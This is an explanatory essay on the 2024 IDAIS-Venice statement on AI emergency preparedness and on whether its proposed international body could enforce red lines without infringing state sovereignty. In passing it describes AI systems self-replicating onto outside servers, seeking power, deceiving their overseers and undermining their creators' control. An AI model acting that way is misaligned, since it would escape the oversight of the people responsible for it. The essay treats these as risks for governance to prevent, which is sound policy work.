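# The enforcement objection to the IDAIS-Venice emergency preparedness proposals

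## What the Venice statement proposed and who would carry it out

The Venice statement is a set of proposals for how states should prepare for emergencies involving advanced artificial intelligence. AI scientists and policy experts from China, the United States, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere agreed on it in September 2024, at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and published it as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They asked each state to set up a domestic AI safety authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and asked states to jointly create an international body to bring these authorities together.

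The enforcement objection to this plan is that the international body could not compel anyone. Enforcement means penalizing a state or developer that breaks a rule, or physically or legally preventing the breach. A related worry concerns sovereignty, a state's right to make and apply law in its own territory without outside authority. A body with the power to compel would seem to infringe that right.

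How far either complaint applies depends on what the signatories asked for. Their statement is much milder than the New York Times summary of it. Tobin (2024), *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, ran under a summary line about scientists wanting "an international authority to oversee artificial intelligence".

### The meeting and the people who signed

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the dialogues in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. Russell teaches at Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs. It hosted the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, over several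 days in early September. The scientists drafted the statement, then presented it to policymakers who joined them for the later part of the meeting.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part remotely and signed. Several other signatories know from their own careers how hard it is to bind states and companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Xue Lan runs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. Fu Ying is a former Chinese diplomat, and Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights commissioner. Given the signatories' experience, the statement's gaps on enforcement are probably deliberate.

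Published lists of signatories differ slightly. IDAIS's profiles list Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song as Venice signatories, but its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not. All the signatories on both lists are individuals, and no government signed.

IDAIS (2023) had already used the phrase "global public good" at the first dialogue, near Oxford. In economics, a public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, so everyone is tempted to let somebody else pay. A state that spends nothing on AI safety still benefits from other states' caution. Calling AI safety a global public good therefore raises the question of who makes states contribute.

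### The red lines from Beijing

FAR.AI, the American nonprofit that then housed the Safe AI Forum, described the Venice meeting in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) as focusing on enforcement mechanisms for the red lines from the previous dialogue. A red line is something an AI system must never do or enable. Participants in the Beijing dialogue of March 2024 set out five of them in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

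- No system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people have expressly approved this and help it to do so.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
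- No system should be able to keep its designers or regulators mistaken about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other lines.

The Beijing signatories also outlined how to enforce these red lines, in blunter terms than the Venice text uses. They said governments should immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit should determine whether each country's regulations meet global standards, and access to global markets "should be conditioned" on the result. Such a market-access condition admits only products from compliant developers or countries.

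In the Venice statement, which came out of a meeting about enforcement six months later, the market condition became one example of what states can do, and "dialogue and collaboration" on auditing replaced the international audit. The statement does not explain why these proposals were weakened.

### The three proposals

The Venice signatories wrote that the international community "should consider" setting up three processes. Under one of these, Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions, domestic authorities would meet and commit to model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. An international coordinating body, which the signatories left unnamed, would help states reach these agreements. Some states already had AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test models and work on standards. The signatories praised these institutes and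 wanted states to have authorities that could also respond when something goes wrong.

The Safety Assurance Framework operates within each country. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must show their domestic authority that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines. The evidence required depends on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Limited testing is enough below the threshold, but above it the developer must provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, because testing alone gives only a coarse picture of a model.

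The Venice statement says states "should" require regular testing and independent audits before deployment, with auditors given access to a developer's staff, systems and records. It says states "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would safely shut a model down if someone ran it in an environment its safety case does not cover.

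The statement is unclear about when the safety case is due. The summary places it before deployment. The detailed section covers systems that developers "develop or deploy", but only the optional expert approval clearly applies to training. The timing matters because a model could cross a red line such as self-replication on its developer's own servers before any release.

The remaining proposal is for research into verification, meaning ways to check whether developers' and states' claims about their AI systems are true. Governments, philanthropists, companies and experts would support it through dedicated global funds. States would first use the methods to check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards in its safety case are in place. The statement says the methods may later let states check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The candidate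 tools are independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips. They would have to protect confidential information because, Tobin reported, the group did not want companies to have to share trade secrets with competitors.

Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema magazine that September, printed a slightly different version of the statement. In that version, the research funds eventually reach a third of AI research and development, while the archived official text has "a significant fraction". The Noema version also requires a safety case to show a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner". The passage on enforcement is the same in both.

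### Who owes what to whom

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Developers, under rules each state adopts | Their domestic authority | Which models count, and whether other states see the register |
| Disclosure | Developers, under rules each state adopts | Their domestic authority | What they disclose, and what the authority passes on abroad |
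| Incident reporting | Experts and authorities set up the system | No recipient named | What an incident is, who reports it and how fast |
| Tripwires | States | Other states, through the coordinating body | What a tripwire is and what follows when a model hits one |
| Contingency plans | Domestic authorities, jointly | One another | Who activates the plan and who takes charge |
| Safety case | Developers of models above a threshold | Their domestic authority | Who sets the threshold, and what follows a rejection |
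| Audits | Developers owe access | Independent third parties | Who chooses and pays the auditors |
| Post-deployment monitoring | States owe a process for it | No recipient named | Who does the daily monitoring |

Some of these entries are inferences. For instance, the signatories never said explicitly that a developer registers with its own government, but Tobin reported the plan that way and the Beijing text calls for domestic registration. They also didn't define "tripwire". It presumably means a sign that triggers a response, with both chosen in advance. The official Chinese translation in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) supports this reading, since it uses the term 预警触发点, "early-warning trigger points".

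The clearest duties are those that developers would owe to their own governments or to auditors those governments require. States would mostly promise each other to adopt similar rules at home.

### How much power the coordinating body would have

Under the Venice statement, the body "would ensure" that states adopt and implement a minimal set of preparedness measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. An institution can ensure that a state does something if it can inspect, withhold benefits or punish, but the statement gives the body none of those powers.

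The body "could" also, "over time", set standards for verification methods and commit to using them "to enforce domestic implementations" of the Safety Assurance Framework. This is the only place where the text connects the body with enforcement, and the role is optional and has no date.

Under the Venice statement, the verification methods "can be mutually enforced" through incentives and penalties, "such as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". The English text does not specify who enforces them, but in the Chinese translation states supervise one another through rewards and penalties. On that reading, the coordinating body provides the standard, and each government decides for itself whether to close its market to a country that does not meet it.

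The signatories assigned a separate task, preventing the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, to an international regime that states should build "in the longer term". They called the coordinating body an "initial coordination mechanism".

The Venice statement contains no treaty text for states to sign and no voting rule. The body it proposes would have no right to send inspectors into a data centre, because audits would take place under national law. The statement also sets out no procedure for imposing a sanction once a breach is found. These omissions are understandable in a short statement by people who cannot bind governments, but they mean that the "international authority" described in press coverage would have very little power.

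Some of the same scientists have since asked for firmer arrangements. The statement from the April 2026 London dialogue, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for thresholds in cyberattack capability that trigger testing and delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". That October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Hinton and Bengio joined a call for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks.

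### When a model crosses a threshold

If someone detected models starting to improve themselves autonomously, Hadfield asked Tobin, "who are you going to call?" Suppose every state has adopted the Venice proposals, and a developer in country A is testing an unreleased model. The model completes most of the steps needed to copy itself onto outside servers.

The developer ran the test because country A requires regular testing for dangerous capabilities. The result can cross an early-warning threshold only if someone has already defined one, but the signatories wrote only that "we should set" thresholds and did not say who "we" are. Country A could set a different threshold from its neighbours. The signatories also set no deadline for the developer to report the result.

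Once A's authority knows, it can demand a safety case. If A has adopted the optional rule on expert approval, training stops until independent experts are satisfied. Otherwise, the developer may be able to continue training while it writes the safety case. The obvious consequence of a failed safety case is that the model stays unreleased, but the signatories did not say this, or what should happen to the model in the meantime.

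A's authority would then presumably alert the coordinating body. Its duty to do so falls under incident reporting, and it is unclear whether a worrying test result counts as an incident, since nobody was harmed and the test worked as intended. Even if it does count, the text does not specify who receives the report, how soon, or how much of the developer's confidential information is shared with it.

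If states have made a capability a tripwire, an AI system that reaches it automatically triggers a response, which could range from a phone call to a halt on similar training runs in every participating country. The signatories left the choice of response to later negotiation.

The global contingency plan, which the domestic authorities should have drawn up together, covers severe incidents and catastrophic risks. The signatories did not describe its contents. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site about the network of AI Safety Institutes, offers some idea of what a cross-border response needs: protocols for data-sharing, joint evaluations and emergency communication. With those in place, experts from countries B and C could repeat A's test and look for the same ability in their own models. Somebody would still have to decide that the situation was serious enough to activate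 the plan, and the signatories did not specify who.

Now suppose A's authority accepts the safety case and B's experts think it is wrong. B can ask to see the safety case, but A has no stated duty to hand it over. The coordinating body can convene the two authorities, but it cannot overrule A's decision or order the developer to stop. B can bar A's AI products from its own market if it judges that A has broken the global standard. The statement gives no procedure for establishing that A broke the standard or for deciding when B should let the products back in.

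## The objection that the bodies could not compel states and would infringe sovereignty

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the Venice statement by name on either ground. Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), published by the think tank Carnegie Europe a month after the Venice meeting, is the closest in time, but it criticises AI summits and voluntary codes. Other critics were writing about treaties in general, or about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. The US government has made the bluntest objections, but to UN-style governance rather than the IDAIS plan. Anyone raising the objection against Venice therefore has to borrow these arguments, and some fit better than others.

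### Why a body that can only convene might fail

Csernatoni complained that most international AI frameworks, including those from the OECD and UNESCO, are voluntary, so companies can pick which guidelines to follow. The article calls this "good intentions without teeth". Making a framework legally binding does not by itself solve this problem. Csernatoni thought the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a treaty, lacked a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcing compliance.

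All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its voluntary recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reported that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO on the tools for carrying it out. The rest suffered no consequences. Some may have lacked the staff, so the figure doesn't prove they were unwilling.

Those duties were fairly easy to meet. Some of the Venice duties would be too, since registering a model takes a developer little more than paperwork. Holding back a model after a failed safety case is harder, and how much a developer loses depends on whether it is ahead. A developer with a six-month lead loses all of it by stopping for six months, while one that is six months behind loses much less, and gains if the leader stops. So the states with the most advanced developers, whose compliance matters most, also have the strongest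 reason to break the agreement, and a body that can only convene meetings has no way to counter that incentive.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the general form of this argument. It responds to scholars it calls the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars hold that violations usually come from vague wording, weak administrations or events outside a government's control, and that the remedies are better dispute settlement, technical help and more transparency.

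Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but thought it proved very little, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. A school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and switches to easier pieces will still make few mistakes, but that doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which they defined as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

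They modelled the problem as a repeated prisoners' dilemma over tariffs. Each state does best in the short run by cheating, but both are better off if both comply than if neither does. A treaty holds only if punishment costs the cheat at least as much as cheating gains. In symbols, cheating does not pay when

D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × (C − N)

Here C is what a state gets per period when everyone complies, N is what it gets when nobody does, and D is what it gets by cheating while the other side complies. Punishment lasts n periods. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit of benefit received one period from now.

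With δ at 0.95 and starting tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty cutting tariffs by 5 percent needed only two periods of punishment to hold. Deeper cuts needed longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The tariff numbers don't apply to AI, but the inequality helps show why AI might be a hard case. If a state expects a decisive advantage from finishing a model first, D is very large. The right-hand side also shrinks if the state expects its lead to protect it from later punishment.

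Downs and colleagues drew their evidence from treaties. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so it was easy to comply with. When world trade rules became much more demanding in the 1990s, states also made the penalties for breaking them more automatic.

Downs and colleagues admitted some of the gaps in their case. The INF treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and the START treaty of 1991 cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet system was disappearing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That seems a better answer for START than for INF. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

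The model only applies where states benefit from cheating. If governments came to believe that an uncontrollable AI system would hurt its own makers first, holding back would be in the leading country's interest, and a convening body might be enough. Much of the disagreement over the Venice proposals is about whether governments will believe this in time.

Transparency alone is of limited help. Downs and colleagues cited an old article by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?", for the point that detecting a violation matters because of the reaction it provokes. Country B could use the verification methods that the Venice signatories want developed to learn that country A's developer had kept training a dangerous model, but B would still need a way to respond.

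### What a state would give up

A body strong enough to meet these points would need powers that states now keep for themselves. If outsiders audited a country's AI rules, as the Beijing signatories proposed, its parliament could still pass any law, but the outsiders would decide whether that law was good enough.

Checks on training runs would reach further into a state's territory. To confirm that a government had declared all its large runs, inspectors would need some idea of what was happening in every big data centre, including any the government had not disclosed. Mechanisms built into chips might do some of this checking without a visit, but the state would then depend on whoever designed the mechanism and controlled its keys. For most countries, that would probably be a foreign company subject to foreign law.

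Concerns about secrecy make all of this harder for states to accept. Roberts and colleagues argued that states compete over AI because a breakthrough can bring both commercial and military advantages. They pointed to US export controls on semiconductors and to China's policy of "military–civil fusion", which moves technology between the military and civilian sectors. A government with such a policy would struggle to separate out a civilian part of its AI industry for inspection. An inspector who learned how much computing power went into a training run might also learn something about the country's military capacity.

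Roberts and colleagues concluded that an IAEA for AI was unviable. It would need "an unprecedented set of powers", including access to what private companies were developing. They also noted that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A consensus that nuclear weapons threatened human existence had helped, but they saw no such consensus on AI.

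This argument applies less strongly to the Venice plan than to an IAEA for AI. Roberts and colleagues had in mind a regulator for the full range of AI problems, while the Venice body would deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They granted that so few places can build or regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the US might be enough for the key risks, though they saw little sign of one. Their argument also concerns what states will accept, not whether states are right to refuse. The claim that outside authority is wrong in principle comes from governments.

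### What Washington and Beijing have said

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* noted that the statement contained no substantial commitments on safety, so fear of a powerful enforcer can hardly have been the reason. Britain's explanation was closer to the enforcement objection. A government spokesperson quoted in the Deccan Herald said the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance".

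The US made its position explicit at the UN Security Council that September. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said the way forward lay partly in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress, which dismisses the Venice signatories' reason for wanting an international body.

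The US was alone in pushing back at the UN that month, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and seemed sceptical even of voluntary compacts. Axios (2025) concluded that the US might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters, which is the consequence that matters most for the Venice plan. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

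At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the US would watch AI through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

What Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November is less certain, because press reports differ on one word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as saying the US opposes "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". The difference matters because the Venice plan relies mainly on domestic authorities, and a strong American authority would be compatible with opposing "globalist" regulation but not "robust"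 regulation. The September speech makes "globalist" plausible, but in both versions Trump went on to reject "anything to control and stifle" the technology. He also told the leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management.

The US government objects to outside authority over American AI but is willing to exercise authority over data centres in other countries. Business Standard reported that, days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule under which data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need US licences to supply customers with advanced American chips. The rule was meant to keep China from using computing power offshore.

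China has been much more supportive of international governance. At the September 2025 Security Council meeting, its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, backed "a central role" for the UN and mentioned China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organization. Xi Jinping, speaking in Shenzhen on the day Trump spoke, called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

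None of this commits China to accepting inspectors. Ma did not mention sovereignty, but wanted governance rules based on "broad consensus", which suggests that China would expect a say in any rule that bound it. As a permanent member of the Security Council, China could also veto any attempt to enforce rules through the Council. Ma most sharply criticized technological barriers and "high fences around a small yard", a common description of US export controls.

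Russia's delegate was more direct, calling for "respect for state sovereignty" and for AI developers to comply with national laws. He also asked who would decide what counts as responsible use, and expected it to be a small group of mostly Western countries. Governments could have the same suspicion about who would set the Venice plan's early-warning thresholds.

### Whether one complaint can be met without worsening the other

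Inspectors, penalties and a right to halt training would answer the enforcement complaint, but a coordinating body with those powers starts to look like the "centralized control" Kratsios rejected. Without them, it becomes another forum of the sort Csernatoni criticised. The two complaints mostly come from different people, so there is usually no inconsistency. A critic who makes both should say what arrangement would satisfy them, because otherwise the argument counts against almost any international agreement.

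How hard it is to compel states without infringing their sovereignty depends on who holds the power to enforce. Downs and colleagues did not think enforcement required a central enforcer, and suspected that the most effective schemes would be decentralised, with individual states acting under their own law or linking one issue to another.

Their most relevant example is oil pollution. International rules had limited tankers' discharges at sea since 1954, with little success. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance with the tank rule became almost perfect. Each state used the authority it already had over its own ports, so no international navy was needed.

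The market-access condition in the Venice statement would work in much the same way, since A could keep its laws if it was willing to lose B's market. But AI models are harder to control this way than tankers, because a tanker has to dock somewhere, while a state can train a model and use it in its own army or laboratories without selling it abroad. Sanctions also require economic power. The managerial school objected that only major powers can impose them unilaterally, and that they work best against weak countries. The most likely targets in AI are the United States and China, and either could retaliate.

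A gives up no sovereignty if its own authority does the enforcing. That could stop a reckless company, but it fails if A's government wants the model finished.

The conflict is hardest to avoid over inspection. B can punish A from home, but it probably can't tell from there what is running in A's data centres, so someone or something has to look inside. A could agree to this in a treaty, and sovereign states often accept limits that way. EU members even strengthened a common court's power to monitor and punish them. Consent answers the complaint that outsiders are imposing their authority, but A would still have military secrets to protect and could later withdraw.

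Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that agreements had to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that people were developing software and hardware to verify them. If those tools can confirm a claim without exposing the information around it, inspection will be less intrusive for states. The tools alone would not persuade a government that declined to sign even the Paris statement, which granted no inspection rights.

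## The signatories' case for starting without a global enforcer

Hadfield's argument for the Venice plan did not depend on anyone's power to punish a state. Hadfield asked the New York Times whom you would call in a catastrophe, to make the point that nobody had an answer. The article, which Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted, also reports Hadfield as saying that if AI systems developed dangerous abilities today, there would be no plan for reining them in.

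An emergency contact and a plan are useful even if nobody can impose sanctions. Suppose country A finds that a model has copied itself onto servers in country B. A wants help because its police can't reach the servers, and B wants to know about the copy. If the two have arranged nothing beforehand, A's officials must find out who in B can disconnect a data centre, persuade that person the threat is real, and decide how much of the developer's confidential information they may pass on. That could take days, and a threat of sanctions wouldn't shorten the delay because B was already willing to help.

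In the Venice text, IDAIS warned that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" and asked states to agree on preparations however long advanced AI takes to develop. The signatories thought two intergovernmental summits and the new AI Safety Institutes had shown that states could cooperate on safety despite their rivalry. They also asked governments to treat safety as a field of technical cooperation, separate from the competition over capabilities. In the host institute's magazine, Gardels cited the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. About thirty scientists began them in 1957 with no official power, and the conferences helped bring about several arms-control treaties.

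The signatories did not argue that enforcement was unnecessary, and their statement does not answer the complaint about sovereignty. A fuller defence has to draw on other material, including a proposal that one signatory, Robert Trager, had published with other co-authors a year earlier.

### Duties states would keep anyway

Whether a duty needs enforcement depends on what a state gains by breaking it. A government that hides a model spreading across the internet gains very little, since its own networks are at risk too and it will probably need foreign help. Similarly, once every authority knows who will do what under a contingency plan, a state that departs from the plan mostly makes its own emergency worse. States need to talk to each other to set up such arrangements, but they don't need a global enforcer.

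Halting at a tripwire or withholding a finished model is different, because a state gains most by carrying on while the others stop. This is the prisoners' dilemma that Downs and colleagues modelled, and the enforcement objection is strongest here.

It is less clear that states would carry out other duties voluntarily. A government may want to keep a model off its register to hide it from rivals. A state would probably report a model that had already escaped abroad, but reporting a near miss inside one of its own laboratories would be embarrassing and would show rivals what the model can do. Near misses are also the incidents other countries could learn most from. So the claim that states will warn each other without being forced to is convincing for open emergencies, but less so for the incidents that come before them.

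States' incentives also depend on which danger they have in mind. Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) distinguishes destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Nearly every government has reason to prevent chaos and rogue systems, but a leading state might not mind concentrating power in its own hands.

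### Why states often comply without sanctions

Even the burdensome duties might hold up better than the prisoners' dilemma suggests. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the managerial view of treaties that Downs and colleagues later attacked. They took as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and gave reasons to find this plausible. They didn't claim to have proved it and doubted that anyone could, asking how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

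One reason governments comply with treaties without an enforcer is that officials don't have time to keep weighing the pros and cons of each one. They follow the rule by default, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Negotiation also helps, because a government works out which terms it can accept while it prepares its position. Many departments and White House offices, for example, reviewed the American position on ozone before the 1985 convention.

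A treaty also makes the consequences of doing what it forbids more serious. Chayes and Chayes gave the example of Soviet missile defences. If the Soviet Union had built them with no treaty in place, the United States would have made a limited military or political response. Building them in breach of the 1972 treaty that banned them would have damaged relations between the two countries in all areas.

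Chayes and Chayes thought that states often fail to comply with treaties because they lack the capacity or need more time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported how much they used, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help, so there was little point in punishing them. The Venice plan would probably face the same problem, since few countries have the staff to judge a safety case for a frontier model.

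Chayes and Chayes argued that states seldom use military or economic sanctions because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and may not work. They described a common alternative in which states start with light duties and add heavier ones as they gain experience. The 1985 ozone convention, for example, required states only to cooperate on research, information and policy. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the cause of the damage, states promised to halve their use of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by that date.

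The Venice signatories proposed an "initial coordination mechanism" with a stronger regime to follow, which fits this pattern, though they didn't cite it. The ozone agreements took five years to move from research cooperation to a phase-out, during which scientific agreement was growing. There may be less time to act on AI.

A more serious difficulty with borrowing this argument is that a red line against self-replicating AI might fail after even one serious breach. Chayes and Chayes asked only for an acceptable overall level of compliance, and compared treaties to a highway that still works when the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. They recognised that treaties bearing on national security call for stricter compliance because the stakes are so high, but found that governments tolerated some violations there too.

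The tendency to comply also applies only to states that join a treaty. Chayes and Chayes recalled that the United States sponsored the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, then rejected the resulting treaty after more than ten years of talks.

### What remains under each state's control

Under the Venice plan, only a developer's own government could order it to stop training. States would not need identical rules, but the signatories asked them to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability", meaning that each state would accept another's safety framework if it gave comparable assurance.

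A developer that had satisfied A's authority might not have to repeat the whole process in B. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a precedent in electrical equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission has its testing bodies review one another, and it forbids countries to repeat tests that another member has done. For AI, the obvious risk is that states recognise a lax authority for the sake of good relations.

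Joining a treaty restricts a state, but lawyers have long distinguished this from a loss of sovereignty. The usual authority is the *S.S. Wimbledon* case of 1923. In March 1921, German officials refused to let the steamship Wimbledon carry munitions bound for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that it was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and that the treaty couldn't take away its right to act as a neutral.

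Britain, France, Italy and Japan took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which dates from the League of Nations era, and won. The judges accepted that a treaty limits how a state uses its sovereign rights, but did not consider this an abandonment of sovereignty. They called the right to enter into international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty".

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI treaty would be illegitimate in principle, but not to a government that doesn't want one, since refusing to sign is also a use of sovereignty. Wimbledon is also an uncomfortable precedent because Germany had signed the treaty as a defeated power, so its consent was legally valid but not very free. A small country that had to adopt AI rules written by others or lose its export markets would be in a milder version of that position.

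### Using market access as the penalty

The Venice signatories mentioned market access only in a phrase. Trager and colleagues had already worked out how a market-access penalty might operate, and their scheme is the most developed answer to the enforcement objection that any signatory has put their name to.

1. States agree on minimum standards for advanced civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization.
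2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. It might license large training runs, the firms that carry them out and the data centres that host them.
3. The organisation audits the state, not the company. It checks that the rules are on the books and that the state is able to enforce them, and then certifies the state or declines to.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
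5. They can also refuse to sell advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

Trager and colleagues took the design from existing industries. In aviation, a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The agency can't ground airlines, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of the international standards. The EU and China have related policies.

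In shipping, ports enforce the ballast-tank rule. The International Maritime Organization also audits member states, and ships from a state that fails key standards may face the same penalties. The model from finance is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks whether countries have these rules and whether the rules work, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

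In all these cases, states enforce the international body's judgments. This arrangement is weak because each state would prefer that others bear the cost of closing a market. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. A government would then have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. They acknowledged that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that if a few key markets left, the scheme could fall back to the weaker version or collapse.

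That is a large concession given Washington's current position. Trager and colleagues also pointed out that the major powers share an interest in safe aviation and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge somewhat. Software is also harder to stop at a border than aircraft are.

Their scheme does better on sovereignty. Governments could choose how to meet the standards, and domestic regulators would supervise the leading laboratories, so inspectors from a rival power wouldn't need to see inside them. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. Trager and colleagues considered letting a leading state monitor firms in other countries as a condition of trade, but warned that this would be controversial because it would apply one country's law in another's territory.

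### When the threat of exclusion would deter

Exclusion from a market deters a state only if it expects to lose more than it gains:

chance of detection × loss from exclusion > gain from cheating

In a purely illustrative example, a state gains 10 by secretly continuing a forbidden training run, and would lose 40 if it were caught and other countries shut out its AI products. On average, it comes out ahead by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. At 50 percent its expected loss is 20, twice what it gains, while at 20 percent the expected loss is only 8.

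This assumes that the other countries do close their markets. If they catch the cheat half the time but close their markets in only 40 percent of those cases, the chance of punishment is back to 20 percent and the deterrent fails. Better verification would raise the chance of detection. Trager and colleagues' plan to make the bans compulsory is a way to raise the chance that countries close their markets once they detect cheating.

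The threat of exclusion is weakest against the states that matter most, such as the United States and China, because their home markets are so large that they can sell a great deal without exporting anything. If such a country loses 15 from exclusion instead of 40, the others would have to catch it two times out of three to deter it. Export bans on chips could add to the loss, but only if the country still needs to buy chips from the states imposing the ban.

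Exclusion also can't affect a model that a state never sells abroad. Trager and colleagues left AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes out of their proposal because they expected arms control to be slow and difficult. They hoped that civilian rules would become a standard for military systems and that experience with them would make later agreements easier. That may well happen, but until it does, a government could avoid the scheme by moving a project into its defence ministry.

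Exclusion also wouldn't help much in an emergency lasting days. States can close a market quickly when they want to. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh, in Egypt, after a charter flight from the airport there crashed in the Sinai desert. Grounding the flights protected British passengers straight away, but banning a country's AI products would not delete copies of a model that had already spread. A government that believed it was a week away from a decisive lead also might not care about next year's exports. In that situation, Hadfield's contact point would be more useful than a trade sanction.

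### How the signatories' demands have changed

The next IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, kept to the Venice approach. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Trager, Xue and Fu attended. By then the scientists were worried by evidence that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to the organisers' summary, IDAIS called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The summary mentions no penalties for states. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board the same year, Bengio likewise paired AI safety treaties with technology for verifying them.

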